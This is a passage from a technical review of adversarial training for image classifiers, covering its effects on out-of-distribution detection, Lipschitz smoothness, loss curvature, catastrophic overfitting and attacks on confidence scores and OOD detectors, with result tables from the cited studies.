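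KNN declined only modestly on ImageNet, which suggests a smaller loss of information. Differences between the studies could explain this. The CIFAR-10 network had a budget of 8/255, whereas most of the ImageNet networks had much smaller ones. Unlike KNN, the Mahalanobis detector also assumes that the features of each class have a roughly Gaussian distribution. If adversarial training makes this assumption less accurate, the detector could fail even though the features still contain the necessary information.

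Lower accuracy has the weakest support of the three explanations as a main cause, because it accounts for only a small part of the fall in AUROC. There is evidence for both compressed confidence and poorer features, and both probably contribute. To separate their effects, researchers would need to publish results for each combination of robust model and detector, using only correctly classified familiar images. The supplement by Krumpl and colleagues plots the individual combinations but gives exact figures for each model only as averages over the detectors.

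### Choosing a detector for a robust model

A detector that works well with a standard model may be a bad choice for a robust one. Krumpl and colleagues analysed how much of the variation in AUROC across all 56 models each factor explained. The kind of OOD image accounted for 34%. The pairing of model and detector accounted for 21%, more than the model (10%) or the detector (7%) alone, so the ranking of the detectors changes a great deal from model to model. When near-OOD images, which are difficult for every detector, were excluded, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

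The performance of ReAct, which limits unusually large activations in the network, depends heavily on how the network was trained. ReAct wrongly accepted 16.75% of iNaturalist photographs with the original ResNet-50 but 88.55% with the newer TorchVision model, because the newer training removes a pattern of activations that the method relies on. Neither network was adversarially trained, but the result shows that a method that works well on a standard network may not work on one trained differently.

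Among the detectors that use the classifier, the evidence favours those based on distances or on relations between features. KNN and fDBD declined modestly in the range where most models are adversarially trained. GRAM was among the most consistent over the whole collection, with an average AUROC only 1.74 points below its result for the original ResNet-50. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, after adversarial training, the Mahalanobis detector had the lowest false positive rate on MNIST and ImageNet images, but its rate on VOC12 photographs was above 60%.

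In Zhu and colleagues' test, by contrast, plain confidence was almost always the best detector for the robust models. Detectors score higher on their measure for rejecting misclassified images, which confidence does well and GRAM does not do at all. Confidence is therefore a reasonable choice for catching mistakes of every kind, while a feature-based detector is better for recognising new classes.

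Another option is to leave detection to a separate network. Song and colleagues also tested two detectors that don't use the classifier, so adversarial training of the classifier cannot affect them. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct familiar images and flags those it reconstructs badly, while Deep-SVDD learns a boundary around the features of familiar images. The autoencoder wrongly accepted 56.1% of the VOC12 photographs and Deep-SVDD 51.6%. Both did poorly, but all four detectors that used the adversarially trained classifier did worse, accepting 61.4% to 68.7%. The Mahalanobis detector with the standard classifier accepted only 10.8%. Pairing a robust classifier with a standard network for detection could therefore detect unattacked out-of-distribution images much better than a robust classifier alone, but this requires running two networks and leaves the detector open to attack.

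## Direct measurements of smoothness

Adversarial training affects smoothness more consistently than it affects calibration or out-of-distribution detection. Near ordinary test images, the outputs of adversarially trained classifiers change far less than those of standard classifiers. There is less evidence farther from these images, and some of it suggests the opposite. Researchers can only estimate the steepness of a large network, so what each result means depends on how they estimated it.

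### Lower bounds, upper bounds and slopes at single points

A classifier's local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input distance between nearby points. Searching for a pair of points with a high ratio gives a lower bound on this constant, so a high result is more trustworthy than a low one. If a search finds a ratio of 400 for one classifier and 25 for another, the first classifier's constant is at least 400, but the second classifier may look smooth only because the search missed a steeper pair.

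Upper bounds, by contrast, overestimate the Lipschitz constant. The simplest one, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, is usually far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies input *a* by 3 and input *b* by 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. Each layer has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, but together the layers multiply both inputs by only 0.3. The product is 30 times too large because it is exact only when both layers stretch the same direction most.

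Certified methods give tighter upper bounds by analysing the layers together. Many of them use the fact that the slope of an activation function such as ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, and then solve one large optimisation problem for the whole network. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split this problem into small ones, one layer at a time, so the computation grows in proportion to the network's depth. They also tighten the bound for inputs in a small region, where each activation function covers only part of its range, which narrows its possible slopes. The method applies to plain feedforward networks. The networks they compared were trained with a penalty on their slopes instead of adversarial training, so the results don't show how adversarial training affects smoothness.

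Researchers also report the size of the gradient at the image, or of the Jacobian, which is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every pixel value. Both are quick to compute exactly, but a classifier can be flat at an image and steep a short distance away, so they give only another lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, and often a weak one.

### The RobustBench procedure

Croce and colleagues used a search. For each of 256 images, they looked for the two points within 8/255 of the image that give the largest ratio, and then averaged the results:

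$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{x_1,\,x_2 \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x_i} \frac{\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_1}{\|x_1-x_2\|_\infty}$$

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all outputs, and the denominator is the largest change in a pixel value. If three outputs change from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.5, 1.2 and 0.1, the numerator is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. If the largest change in a pixel value is 0.02, the ratio is 40. The search resembles PGD, but it moves both points, and it does so to increase this ratio instead of the loss. It takes 50 steps, each a fifth of the budget.

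The ratio depends on the scale of the outputs, which is unrelated to robustness. Croce and colleagues therefore also computed an "angular" version, which divides each list of outputs by its Euclidean length before comparing the two points. Only the direction of the list then matters, so multiplying all outputs by 10 does not change the result.

This correction is incomplete for logits. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the logit vectors so long that their directions hardly differ, so the classifier would look almost perfectly smooth by the angular measure. Dividing the slope by the margin, as in the bound on the guaranteed radius, avoids both problems at the output. The middle layers have no margin, so the angular version is a reasonable substitute there.

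### Steepness after different kinds of training

Yang and colleagues compared networks they trained themselves, using a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Their search had ten steps and kept one of the two points fixed at the test image, so it measures how fast the output can move away from its value at that image. It can miss a steep stretch between two other nearby points. Their values therefore cannot be compared with those from RobustBench, but comparisons among their own networks are fair.

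The experiments covered standard training, adversarial training and four other methods. Two of these also use perturbed images. Robust self-training adds the loss on the perturbed image, with weight λ, to the loss on the clean one. TRADES instead adds, with weight β, the largest difference between the output at the image and the output anywhere within the perturbation budget. Of the other two methods, one penalizes the slope of the loss and the other penalizes its departure from a straight line. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under ten-step PGD.

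| Training | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | CIFAR-10: Lipschitz constant | Restricted ImageNet: robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet: Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 | 7.89% | 32,228.51 |
| Penalty on slope | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 | 62.14% | 886.75 |
| Penalty on non-linearity | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 | 52.62% | 4,795.66 |
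| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 85.11% | 39.58% | 20.67 | 79.24% | 451.57 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 84.61% | 40.89% | 23.15 | 79.69% | 355.43 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.87% | 41.75% | 23.80 | 81.41% | 394.40 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 | 82.25% | 287.97 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 | 79.90% | 2,144.66 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 22.42 | 82.28% | 396.67 |
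| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 | 82.13% | 200.90 |

Adversarial training reduced the estimated constant by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. On SVHN, the constant fell from 149.82 to 16.51. Yang and colleagues trained each network only once, but differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

A smaller logit scale could explain some of the reduction on CIFAR-10, but probably not most of it. A slope of 425.71 held over the whole budget of 0.031 would change the ten outputs by 13.2 in total, while a slope of 26.23 would change them by 0.8. The two networks' margins probably differ much less. Typical confidences are 99% for a standard model and 70% for a robust one. If the other nine classes are equally likely, these require margins of 6.8 and 3.0 between the top logit and the rest, so the margin roughly halves while the slope falls to a sixteenth.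 The change an attacker can cause would then exceed the standard model's margin but not the robust model's. A change of scale alone would also have left the robust accuracy at zero.

Smoothness is a poor predictor of robustness among networks trained on perturbed images. The rank correlation between the Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy is −0.68 over all ten CIFAR-10 networks in the table, but only −0.11 among the seven trained on perturbed images. The network with a penalty on slope is almost exactly as smooth as the one trained with TRADES at β = 1, but has half the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES at β = 1 and robust self-training at λ = 1 both reach about 80% robust accuracy, although the Lipschitz constant of one network is six times that of the other. Differences in the margin, which the measurements don't include, presumably explain some of these mismatches.

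A smoother network can be less robust. On MNIST, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered a small network's constant from 9.69 to 2.87, but its robust accuracy also fell, from 96.60% to 93.68%, as did its clean accuracy, from 99.26% to 97.54%. The network may have become too flat to separate the classes well.

Yang and colleagues also added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training and usually helps a network do well on new images. With TRADES at β = 6 on CIFAR-10, the constant fell from 13.05 to 8.13 and robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, but with ordinary adversarial training the constant rose from 26.23 to 31.59 and robust accuracy hardly changed. On SVHN, dropout made all the networks trained on perturbed images smoother and more robust. Smoothness near test images thus depends on how well the training carries over to new images as well as on the training objective.

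### Smoothness layer by layer

Croce and colleagues extended these measurements to models from many research groups. To keep the architecture fixed, they first compared only the WideResNet-28-10 models in the RobustBench library. For each layer, they measured how steeply the features change with the image. The standard model was the least smooth at every layer. Adversarial training therefore makes even the early features less sensitive to small changes in the image, rather than only correcting the last layer.

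The two models by Gowal and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues did not follow the expected order among the robust models. They were among the most robust and had the smoothest outputs, but their middle layers were rougher than those of every other model except the standard one. Croce and colleagues suggest that the activation function may be the cause. These two models use Swish, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid function and looks like a rounded ReLU, whereas the others use ReLU.

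The angular measure gave values of the same order of magnitude for all the robust models at every layer. The apparent roughness was therefore largely due to scale, which later layers can undo. It is uncertain whether Swish causes the larger scale. Its slope never exceeds about 1.1, so a single Swish amplifies changes only slightly more than a ReLU, and the two Swish models also differ from the others in their training. An experiment that changed only the activation function could settle the question.

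Croce and colleagues then compared the outputs of a larger group of robust models with various architectures and found that models with a lower Lipschitz constant clearly tended to have higher robust accuracy. This relationship looks stronger than the one among Yang and colleagues' seven networks, perhaps because the RobustBench models cover a wider range of robust accuracies. But Croce and colleagues used the plain Lipschitz constant, not the angular one, and most of these models are underconfident to different degrees, so differences in the scale of their logits could strengthen or weaken the pattern.

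### Curvature of the loss

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the curvature of the loss before and after adversarial training. They took normally trained ResNet-18 networks and trained them further on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Comparing the same network before and after isolates the effect of adversarial examples better than comparing separately trained networks, but it may miss some effects of adversarial training from scratch.

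The Hessian of the loss with respect to a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 eigenvalues, one for each pixel value. Computing it point by point would be misleading for a ReLU network, because the second derivatives of the logits are exactly zero inside each linear region, even if the slope changes abruptly at the next border. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compared the gradients at two points a finite distance h apart:

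$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz)-\nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

Here ℓ is the loss and z is a direction. If the slope is 3 at the image and 5 at a distance of 0.1, the estimated curvature in that direction is 20. The estimate includes all the bends in the loss between the two points, and these bends matter to an attacker who moves a similar distance.

Before training on adversarial examples, the loss was strongly curved in a few directions and nearly flat in most others. After training, the eigenvalues measuring this curvature, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply on both datasets. The decision boundaries also became flatter and moved farther from the images.

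A separate test with attacks of different strength supports this result. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full budget in a single step, in the direction that the gradient at the image indicates. If the loss is nearly linear, this step is close to the best possible attack. If the loss is strongly curved, the gradient soon points the wrong way and an attack with many small steps does much better. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255:

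| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After training on adversarial examples | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Taking 20 steps instead of one lowered the standard network's accuracy by 37.8 percentage points, but the adversarially trained network's by only 4.1. The smaller drop also makes the low Lipschitz constants of adversarially trained networks more believable, because a search that follows gradients is less likely to miss a pair of points between which the output changes steeply if the gradients change little from place to place.

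Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain why curvature matters with a problem of two classes in which the loss is approximately quadratic near the image. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the classifier makes a mistake, ‖g‖ the slope of the loss at the image, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The smallest harmful perturbation r then satisfies

$$\|r\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

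With c = 1 and a slope of 1, a loss with no curvature reaches the threshold at a distance of 1. The guaranteed distance falls to 0.5 with a curvature of 4 and to 0.33 with a curvature of 12. Low curvature protects a classifier only if its slope is also low, because a loss with no curvature and a slope of 10 reaches the threshold at a distance of 0.1.

This guaranteed distance is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the two directions (1 is perfect) was 0.43 before training on adversarial examples and 0.90 afterwards. Two random directions in a space of this size have an alignment of about 0.02. The formula is therefore a good approximation for the adversarially trained network, as long as the loss is close to quadratic.

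Cross-entropy can make the loss curved even when the logits are not. In the first Gaussian example, the logit is a straight line, but at x = 1 the curvature of the loss for a positive image is 0.42 for the standard model and 0.20 for the adversarially trained one, because the latter's logit is half as large. Some of the reduction in curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured could likewise come from smaller logits. Smaller logits are a less likely explanation for the change in the effect of FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient. Rescaling the logits of a two-class model doesn't change those signs. With ten classes it can, though it usually affects them less than it affects the curvature. Testing whether low curvature causes robustness requires training experiments that penalise curvature directly.

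### The breakdown of single-step training

Adversarial training does not always make the loss smoother. Using FGSM instead of PGD to generate the training images saves most of the computation, but the training can suddenly fail, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tracked the local linearity of the loss in small networks on CIFAR-10 as this happened. Their measure was the difference between the actual loss after the FGSM step δ and the loss that the gradient at the image predicts:

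$$\left|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\,\right|$$

This error is zero for a perfectly linear loss. With FGSM training, it stayed low at first, then jumped in the same epoch that robust accuracy under PGD collapsed. With TRADES, which generates its training images in several steps, the error remained negligible throughout.

| Training | Time per epoch | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
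|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.3 minutes | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 1.3 minutes | 78.0% | 50.8% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 5.4 minutes | 78.0% | 50.1% | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 13.2 minutes | 81.0% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 46.4% |

The network trained with plain FGSM seems more robust than the others under FGSM, but has no robustness under PGD. FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point one full step away from the image. A network can meet this objective with a loss that is low at that point but high closer to the image or in other directions. The single step then no longer finds the worst perturbation, so training stops correcting the network's real weaknesses. PGD training makes this harder because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

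FGSM training doesn't always fail this way. Starting FGSM from a random point within the budget produced a network with 41.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the result of PGD training, in about a quarter of the time per epoch. In Li and Yu's comparison, that network was also trained for 30 epochs instead of 80, so the random start may not be the only reason it stayed robust. Still, adversarial training doesn't guarantee a smooth classifier. The measurements by Yang and colleagues and by Croce and colleagues apply to networks that withstand multi-step attacks.

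### Rising upper bounds during training

Upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant show a less favourable trend. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by difficulty, defined as the average loss on the perturbed image over the course of training. The easiest images of a class look very similar, while the hardest are more varied, and some are ambiguous or mislabelled. The team then trained ResNet-18 networks on the 10,000 easiest images, the 10,000 hardest, or 10,000 chosen at random, and estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant.

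| Training images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 59,100 | 60,600 | 145,400 |
| Random 10,000 | 289,800 | 799,600 | 936,300 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 724,200 | 1,176,000 | 5,672,400 |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the bound rose during training for all three groups of images, and fastest for the hardest. By the end, it was 39 times as high for the hardest images as for the easiest. It increased with the ℓ∞ budget in every case. With ℓ2 budgets, harder images again had higher bounds, but the size of the budget had no consistent effect.

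Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the trend. They prove that, for two classes and under certain assumptions about the data, a network that closely fits its perturbed training images must have a Lipschitz constant above a certain minimum. This minimum rises as the perturbation budget or label uncertainty increases, and as the training error falls. An ambiguous or mislabelled image lies close to images with other labels, so a network can fit it only by changing its output over a short distance.

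These results are consistent with the low constants near test images, because the theorem and the upper bounds concern the whole input space, whereas Yang and colleagues searched only within 0.031 of each image. An upper bound can also rise while the true constant stays the same, for example if the layers stretch more in directions that later layers discard. The values in the table are in the tens of thousands or higher, while the searches around CIFAR-10 images gave constants in the tens after adversarial training. The two groups used different networks and distance measures, but the gap is so wide that the upper bounds are a poor guide to the true steepness.

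The experiments also do not show that adversarial training raises the bound more than standard training does, because they include no standard network for comparison. Standard training can raise it too. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) analyses training in general and derives theoretically that the Lipschitz upper bound grows without limit as training approaches convergence.

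The rise may still indicate a real problem. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often falls while the network continues to fit its training images better, which researchers call robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues found no such fall when they trained only on the easiest images, and a severe one when they trained only on the hardest. With the full training set, the network fitted the easy images first, and its robust accuracy on test images fell later, as it began to fit the hard ones. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting. Early stopping, which many of the strongest robust models use, may therefore keep a network smoother than it would become if training continued.

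### Steepness between images

A classifier can be smoother near every image and steeper elsewhere. The smallest ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes is 0.212. A classifier that labels both images correctly has to change its output between them, and can spread the change evenly over the whole distance. If the output must stay constant within 0.031 of each image, the same change has to happen over the remaining 0.150, so the slope there has to be 41% higher. In SVHN the smallest distance is 0.094, which leaves 0.032, so the slope has to be almost three times as high.

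The example shows why a larger budget can lower the local Lipschitz constant while raising the global one. However, real adversarial training does not force the output to be exactly constant, and a network whose output changes less in total, such as an underconfident one, can avoid the steeper slope. The separation theorem limits how steep a classifier has to be, but adversarial training may not find the classifier it describes.

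The published averages also don't show how much the constant varies between images. An average of 26 could mean that nearly all images have a constant of about 26, or that most have a much lower one and a few have a very high one. Both groups searched only around images from the familiar classes. Their results don't show how steep a robust classifier is around an out-of-distribution image, so they give no reason to expect that greater smoothness improves OOD detection.

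### Straighter paths through video

A different kind of curvature describes how a network's features change from one frame of a video to the next. *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell et al., 2023) treats the features of each frame as a point and measures the average angle between one step and the next along the path through these points. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) form a straight path with an angle of 0°, while (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a path with an angle of 90°. Earlier research had found that human perception represents natural videos along straighter paths than the raw pixels do, and the paper examines which networks do the same.

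In the layer before the output, every adversarially trained object-recognition network had a straighter path than its standard counterpart. Most of the adversarially trained networks also had a straighter path than the pixels, whereas the standard networks made it more curved. This pattern held for both convolutional networks and transformers. ℓ2 training gave the straightest paths, with little difference between budgets, while larger budgets gave straighter paths with ℓ∞ training.

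Networks designed to handle noise, blur and similar corruptions, or to give the same answer when an image shifts slightly, did not straighten the videos as adversarially trained networks did. VOneNet, whose first stage imitates the visual cortex, withstands attacks better than a standard convolutional network, but the path bends much more in its later layers than in the pixels. Harrington and colleagues conclude that adversarial training itself, not robustness to attack, produces the straighter paths.

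The main exception is image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel instead of the whole image. Adversarial training made the paths of segmentation networks only slightly straighter, and they remained more curved than the paths of the pixels themselves. Harrington and colleagues attribute this to the task, because a correct segmentation has to follow every movement, while the correct label of an object usually stays the same from frame to frame. So adversarial training seems to straighten paths mainly in tasks where the correct output is stable.

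None of these results measures the loss surface or the Lipschitz constant. Curvature is measured here as an angle, which does not depend on the length of the steps, so features that move a hundred times as far along a path of the same shape have the same curvature. A network's feature paths could therefore be straight even if small changes to the input move the features a long way. The videos also follow natural movements, which may have little in common with the changes an attacker chooses to do the most harm.

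Harrington and colleagues also found that, on videos unlike the training images, the probability of the correct label varied less across the frames for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for a standard one. They took this as a sign of a more stable representation. Low confidence could explain part of this result, since a probability that stays close to zero in every frame cannot vary much. Comparing the two networks after temperature rescaling would help show how much of the difference comes from lower confidence.

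## Attack tests: confidence and detection on perturbed images

Most of the calibration and detection results so far come from unaltered images, but users most need reliable confidence scores when something has gone wrong with an image. Attack tests measure confidence and detection on images changed by an attacker or by a corruption such as noise or fog. There are two kinds of test, and a model can do well in one and fail the other. Some tests try to change the classifier's label, then check whether confidence is still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Others attack the OOD detector by making familiar images look unfamiliar or unfamiliar images look familiar.

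### Confidence after an attack on the label

Grabinski and colleagues attacked their pairs of standard and robust models with PGD and with Square Attack, which makes random changes within the budget until the label flips. None of the models had met Square Attack in training. For six CIFAR-10 models, they report the AUROC of confidence for telling correct predictions from mistakes:

| Architecture | Training | Clean images | PGD | Square Attack |
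|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Standard | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial, modified pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, learned activation function | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

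The standard models' slight advantage on clean images disappears under PGD. Their value of 0.094 means that a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one in about 91% of pairs, so a user who trusted only the most confident predictions would mostly select mistakes. This happens because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, which raises confidence in the wrong class. It also lowers confidence on any image that keeps its label. The exact value is uncertain because the standard models make hardly any correct predictions under PGD.

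The robust models' better results under attack than on clean images are harder to explain. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, moving every image by 0.5 towards the other class lowers this AUROC from about 0.80 to 0.66 for both the standard and the adversarially trained model. The cause may be how the attacks stop. Square Attack ends as soon as the label flips, which leaves the image just beyond the decision boundary, where confidence is low. Some attack software also returns the original image when it fails to change the label. If that happened here, the correct predictions kept their clean-image confidence, and the robust models' values are somewhat too favourable.

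A model under attack can give its correct predictions higher confidence than its mistakes and still be poorly calibrated. The average ECE of the robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 0.19 on clean images to 0.27 under PGD, whereas the Gaussian example predicts perfect calibration on images attacked at the training budget. Suppose a model gets half of the attacked images right, all at 70% confidence, and the other half wrong, all at 40%. The AUROC is then 1, and a user could reject every mistake with a confidence threshold of 50%. The mean confidence of 55% is also close to the accuracy of 50%. But the ECE is 0.35, because the model is underconfident by 30 percentage points in one bin and overconfident by 40 in the other.

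Grabinski and colleagues suggest using such a threshold as a defence. They compared the confidence of correct predictions on clean images with that of the mistakes an attack had caused. For robust models, a threshold could separate the two groups under PGD, while for standard models it failed completely. Under Square Attack, standard models did almost as well as robust ones. However, the attacks only aimed for a wrong label, and an attacker who knew about the threshold would also try to stay above it. (Confidence-calibrated adversarial training builds the same idea into the training, by teaching the network to be uncertain about attacked images.)

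### Attacks and corruptions absent from training

Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust models overfit to the kind of attack they were trained on. On the CIFAR datasets, standard models were at least as accurate as robust ones under Square Attack. In their discussion, they write that both kinds of model detect their own mistakes equally well on clean images, corrupted images and images altered by Square Attack. The table above does not support this for Square Attack, where robust models score between 0.97 and 0.99 and standard models between 0.83 and 0.91. Elsewhere in the paper, they also write that robust models do better at this under Square Attack.

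Their ImageNet accuracies are further evidence against overfitting. The budget was 4/255:

| Model | Clean images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Engstrom and colleagues) | 62.4% | 35.5% | 54.9% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Salman and colleagues) | 63.9% | 42.2% | 56.6% |
| Robust WideResNet-50-2 (Salman and colleagues) | 68.4% | 44.8% | 61.3% |

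Under Square Attack, the standard model lost 65 percentage points of accuracy, while the robust ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues lost only 7. A model that resisted only gradient-based attacks should have lost much more. The CIFAR result may instead reflect a weak run of Square Attack, since a random search does more damage with more attempts.

The ECE doesn't clearly separate robust from standard models either. Under PGD, the robust CIFAR-100 models average 0.231 and the standard models 0.216, a small difference compared with the variation between models. This contradicts a table caption in the paper, according to which robust models have a lower ECE on all kinds of images. Grabinski and colleagues also warn that ECE means little when a model gets almost everything wrong.

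Results on corrupted images support a narrower version of the overfitting claim. On CIFAR-10-C, the confidence of robust models predicted mistakes less well than that of non-robust models at every severity level of fog and of changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. These corruptions all shift colours across the whole image, often by far more than the limit used in training. For example, raising the brightness by a tenth of the full range changes each pixel value by about 25/255, three times the usual limit. Adversarial training may therefore help mainly with small, irregular changes like those it uses. The modified pooling and activation functions, which gave the best results under attack, made little difference on corrupted images.

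### What an attack on a detector does

An attacker can make an OOD detector reject a familiar image by lowering its score, or accept an unfamiliar image by raising its score. In a hospital, the first attack might make the system refuse a normal scan, and the second might let through a scan of the wrong body part, which the classifier would then label as usual. An attacker who can do both has in effect twice the perturbation budget, because the two groups of scores move towards each other.

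In the earlier AUROC example, the familiar images had confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the OOD images 0.7 and 0.5, which gave an AUROC of 83%. If an attack can move any score by 0.1, attacking either group alone lowers the AUROC to 67%, and attacking both lowers it to 42%. Attack tests often give values below 50%, which is worse than a detector that gives every image the same score.

An attack that tests a detector has to target the detector's score. The developers of OSAD had tested their defence only with attacks on the classifier. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) report that OSAD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 81.3% when the attack targeted the label and 54.4% when it targeted the detector.

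### Why robust classification does not protect detection

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs only familiar images, so its loss does not control how the classifier behaves around unfamiliar ones. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) illustrates this with points in a plane. Two squares in the middle contain the familiar classes, and two squares towards opposite corners contain outliers. An attacker can move any point by up to 1.5 in each coordinate, which is half the side of a square. The attacker cannot move a familiar point and an outlier to the same place, so a perfect detector exists.

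They trained four small networks to classify the familiar points and to have low confidence on the outliers. The network trained without perturbations handled all unaltered points correctly, but an attacker could get some familiar points misclassified and some outliers accepted as familiar. Perturbing the familiar points in training gave correct labels everywhere an attack on them could reach. Part of the area around the outliers still passed as familiar, because the network had learned to be uncertain only at the outliers themselves. With only the outliers perturbed, the network detected attacks on them, but attacks on familiar points could still change their labels. Only the network trained on perturbations of both groups withstood both attacks.

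This example makes detection easier than it usually is, because the test outliers come from the same squares as the training outliers. For real images, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, provide a comparison that adds one ingredient at a time. They trained DenseNets on CIFAR-10, in some cases with outliers from a large collection of web images, and attacked both familiar and OOD images with a budget of only 1/255. All the results here use confidence as the detection score:

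| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | False positive rate, no attack | False positive rate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.6% | 10.3% | 51.7% | 100.0% |
| Standard, with unaltered outliers | 98.5% | 25.1% | 4.5% | 100.0% |
| Perturbed familiar images | 87.2% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 98.4% |
| Perturbed familiar images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 10.5% | 88.9% |
| Perturbed familiar images, perturbed outliers (ALOE) | 98.3% | 91.3% | 5.5% | 54.0% |

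Ordinary adversarial training raises the AUROC under attack from 10% to 67%. Adding unaltered outliers to the training raises it to 78%, and perturbing those outliers as well, as ALOE does, raises it to 91%. Chen and colleagues trained each network only once, but the gains are large. ALOE still has a false positive rate of 54% under attack, which would make it hard to rely on.

ALOE, short for adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure, adds a term for the outliers to the usual training objective:

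$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{familiar}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) \Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{outlier}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),u\big) \Big]$$

Here u is the uniform distribution over classes, and λ controls how much the outliers count. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.5. Training uses the inner search to find the perturbation that makes the network most confident about an outlier, then lowers that confidence. RATIO uses the same objective with an ℓ2 budget.

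With a perturbation budget of 1/255, this protection hardly reduces performance on clean images. ALOE reached an accuracy of 93.9%, against 94.1% for standard training, and its detection was almost as good as with training on unaltered outliers. But this budget is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 ALOE's AUROC under attack was only 75.5%.

### Detection defences at the usual budget

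Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested earlier defences at 8/255. They averaged the AUROC over eight OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar one. The table also contains ATD, their own method:

| Classifier or method, and detection score | No attack | Attack on familiar images | Attack on OOD images | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
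| Adversarial training, confidence | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| Helper-based adversarial training, Mahalanobis | 78.9% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% |
| ALOE, confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

When the attack changed both familiar and OOD images, every earlier method scored below 50%, and the best reached 41.5%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe almost all earlier defences as worse than random. That is fair for this attack but too broad for attacks on only one group, where several defences stayed above 50%. An attacker who can alter camera images before they reach the system could change both groups. Someone who submits images to a website may only control the OOD images, so the results for attacks on one group are more relevant there.

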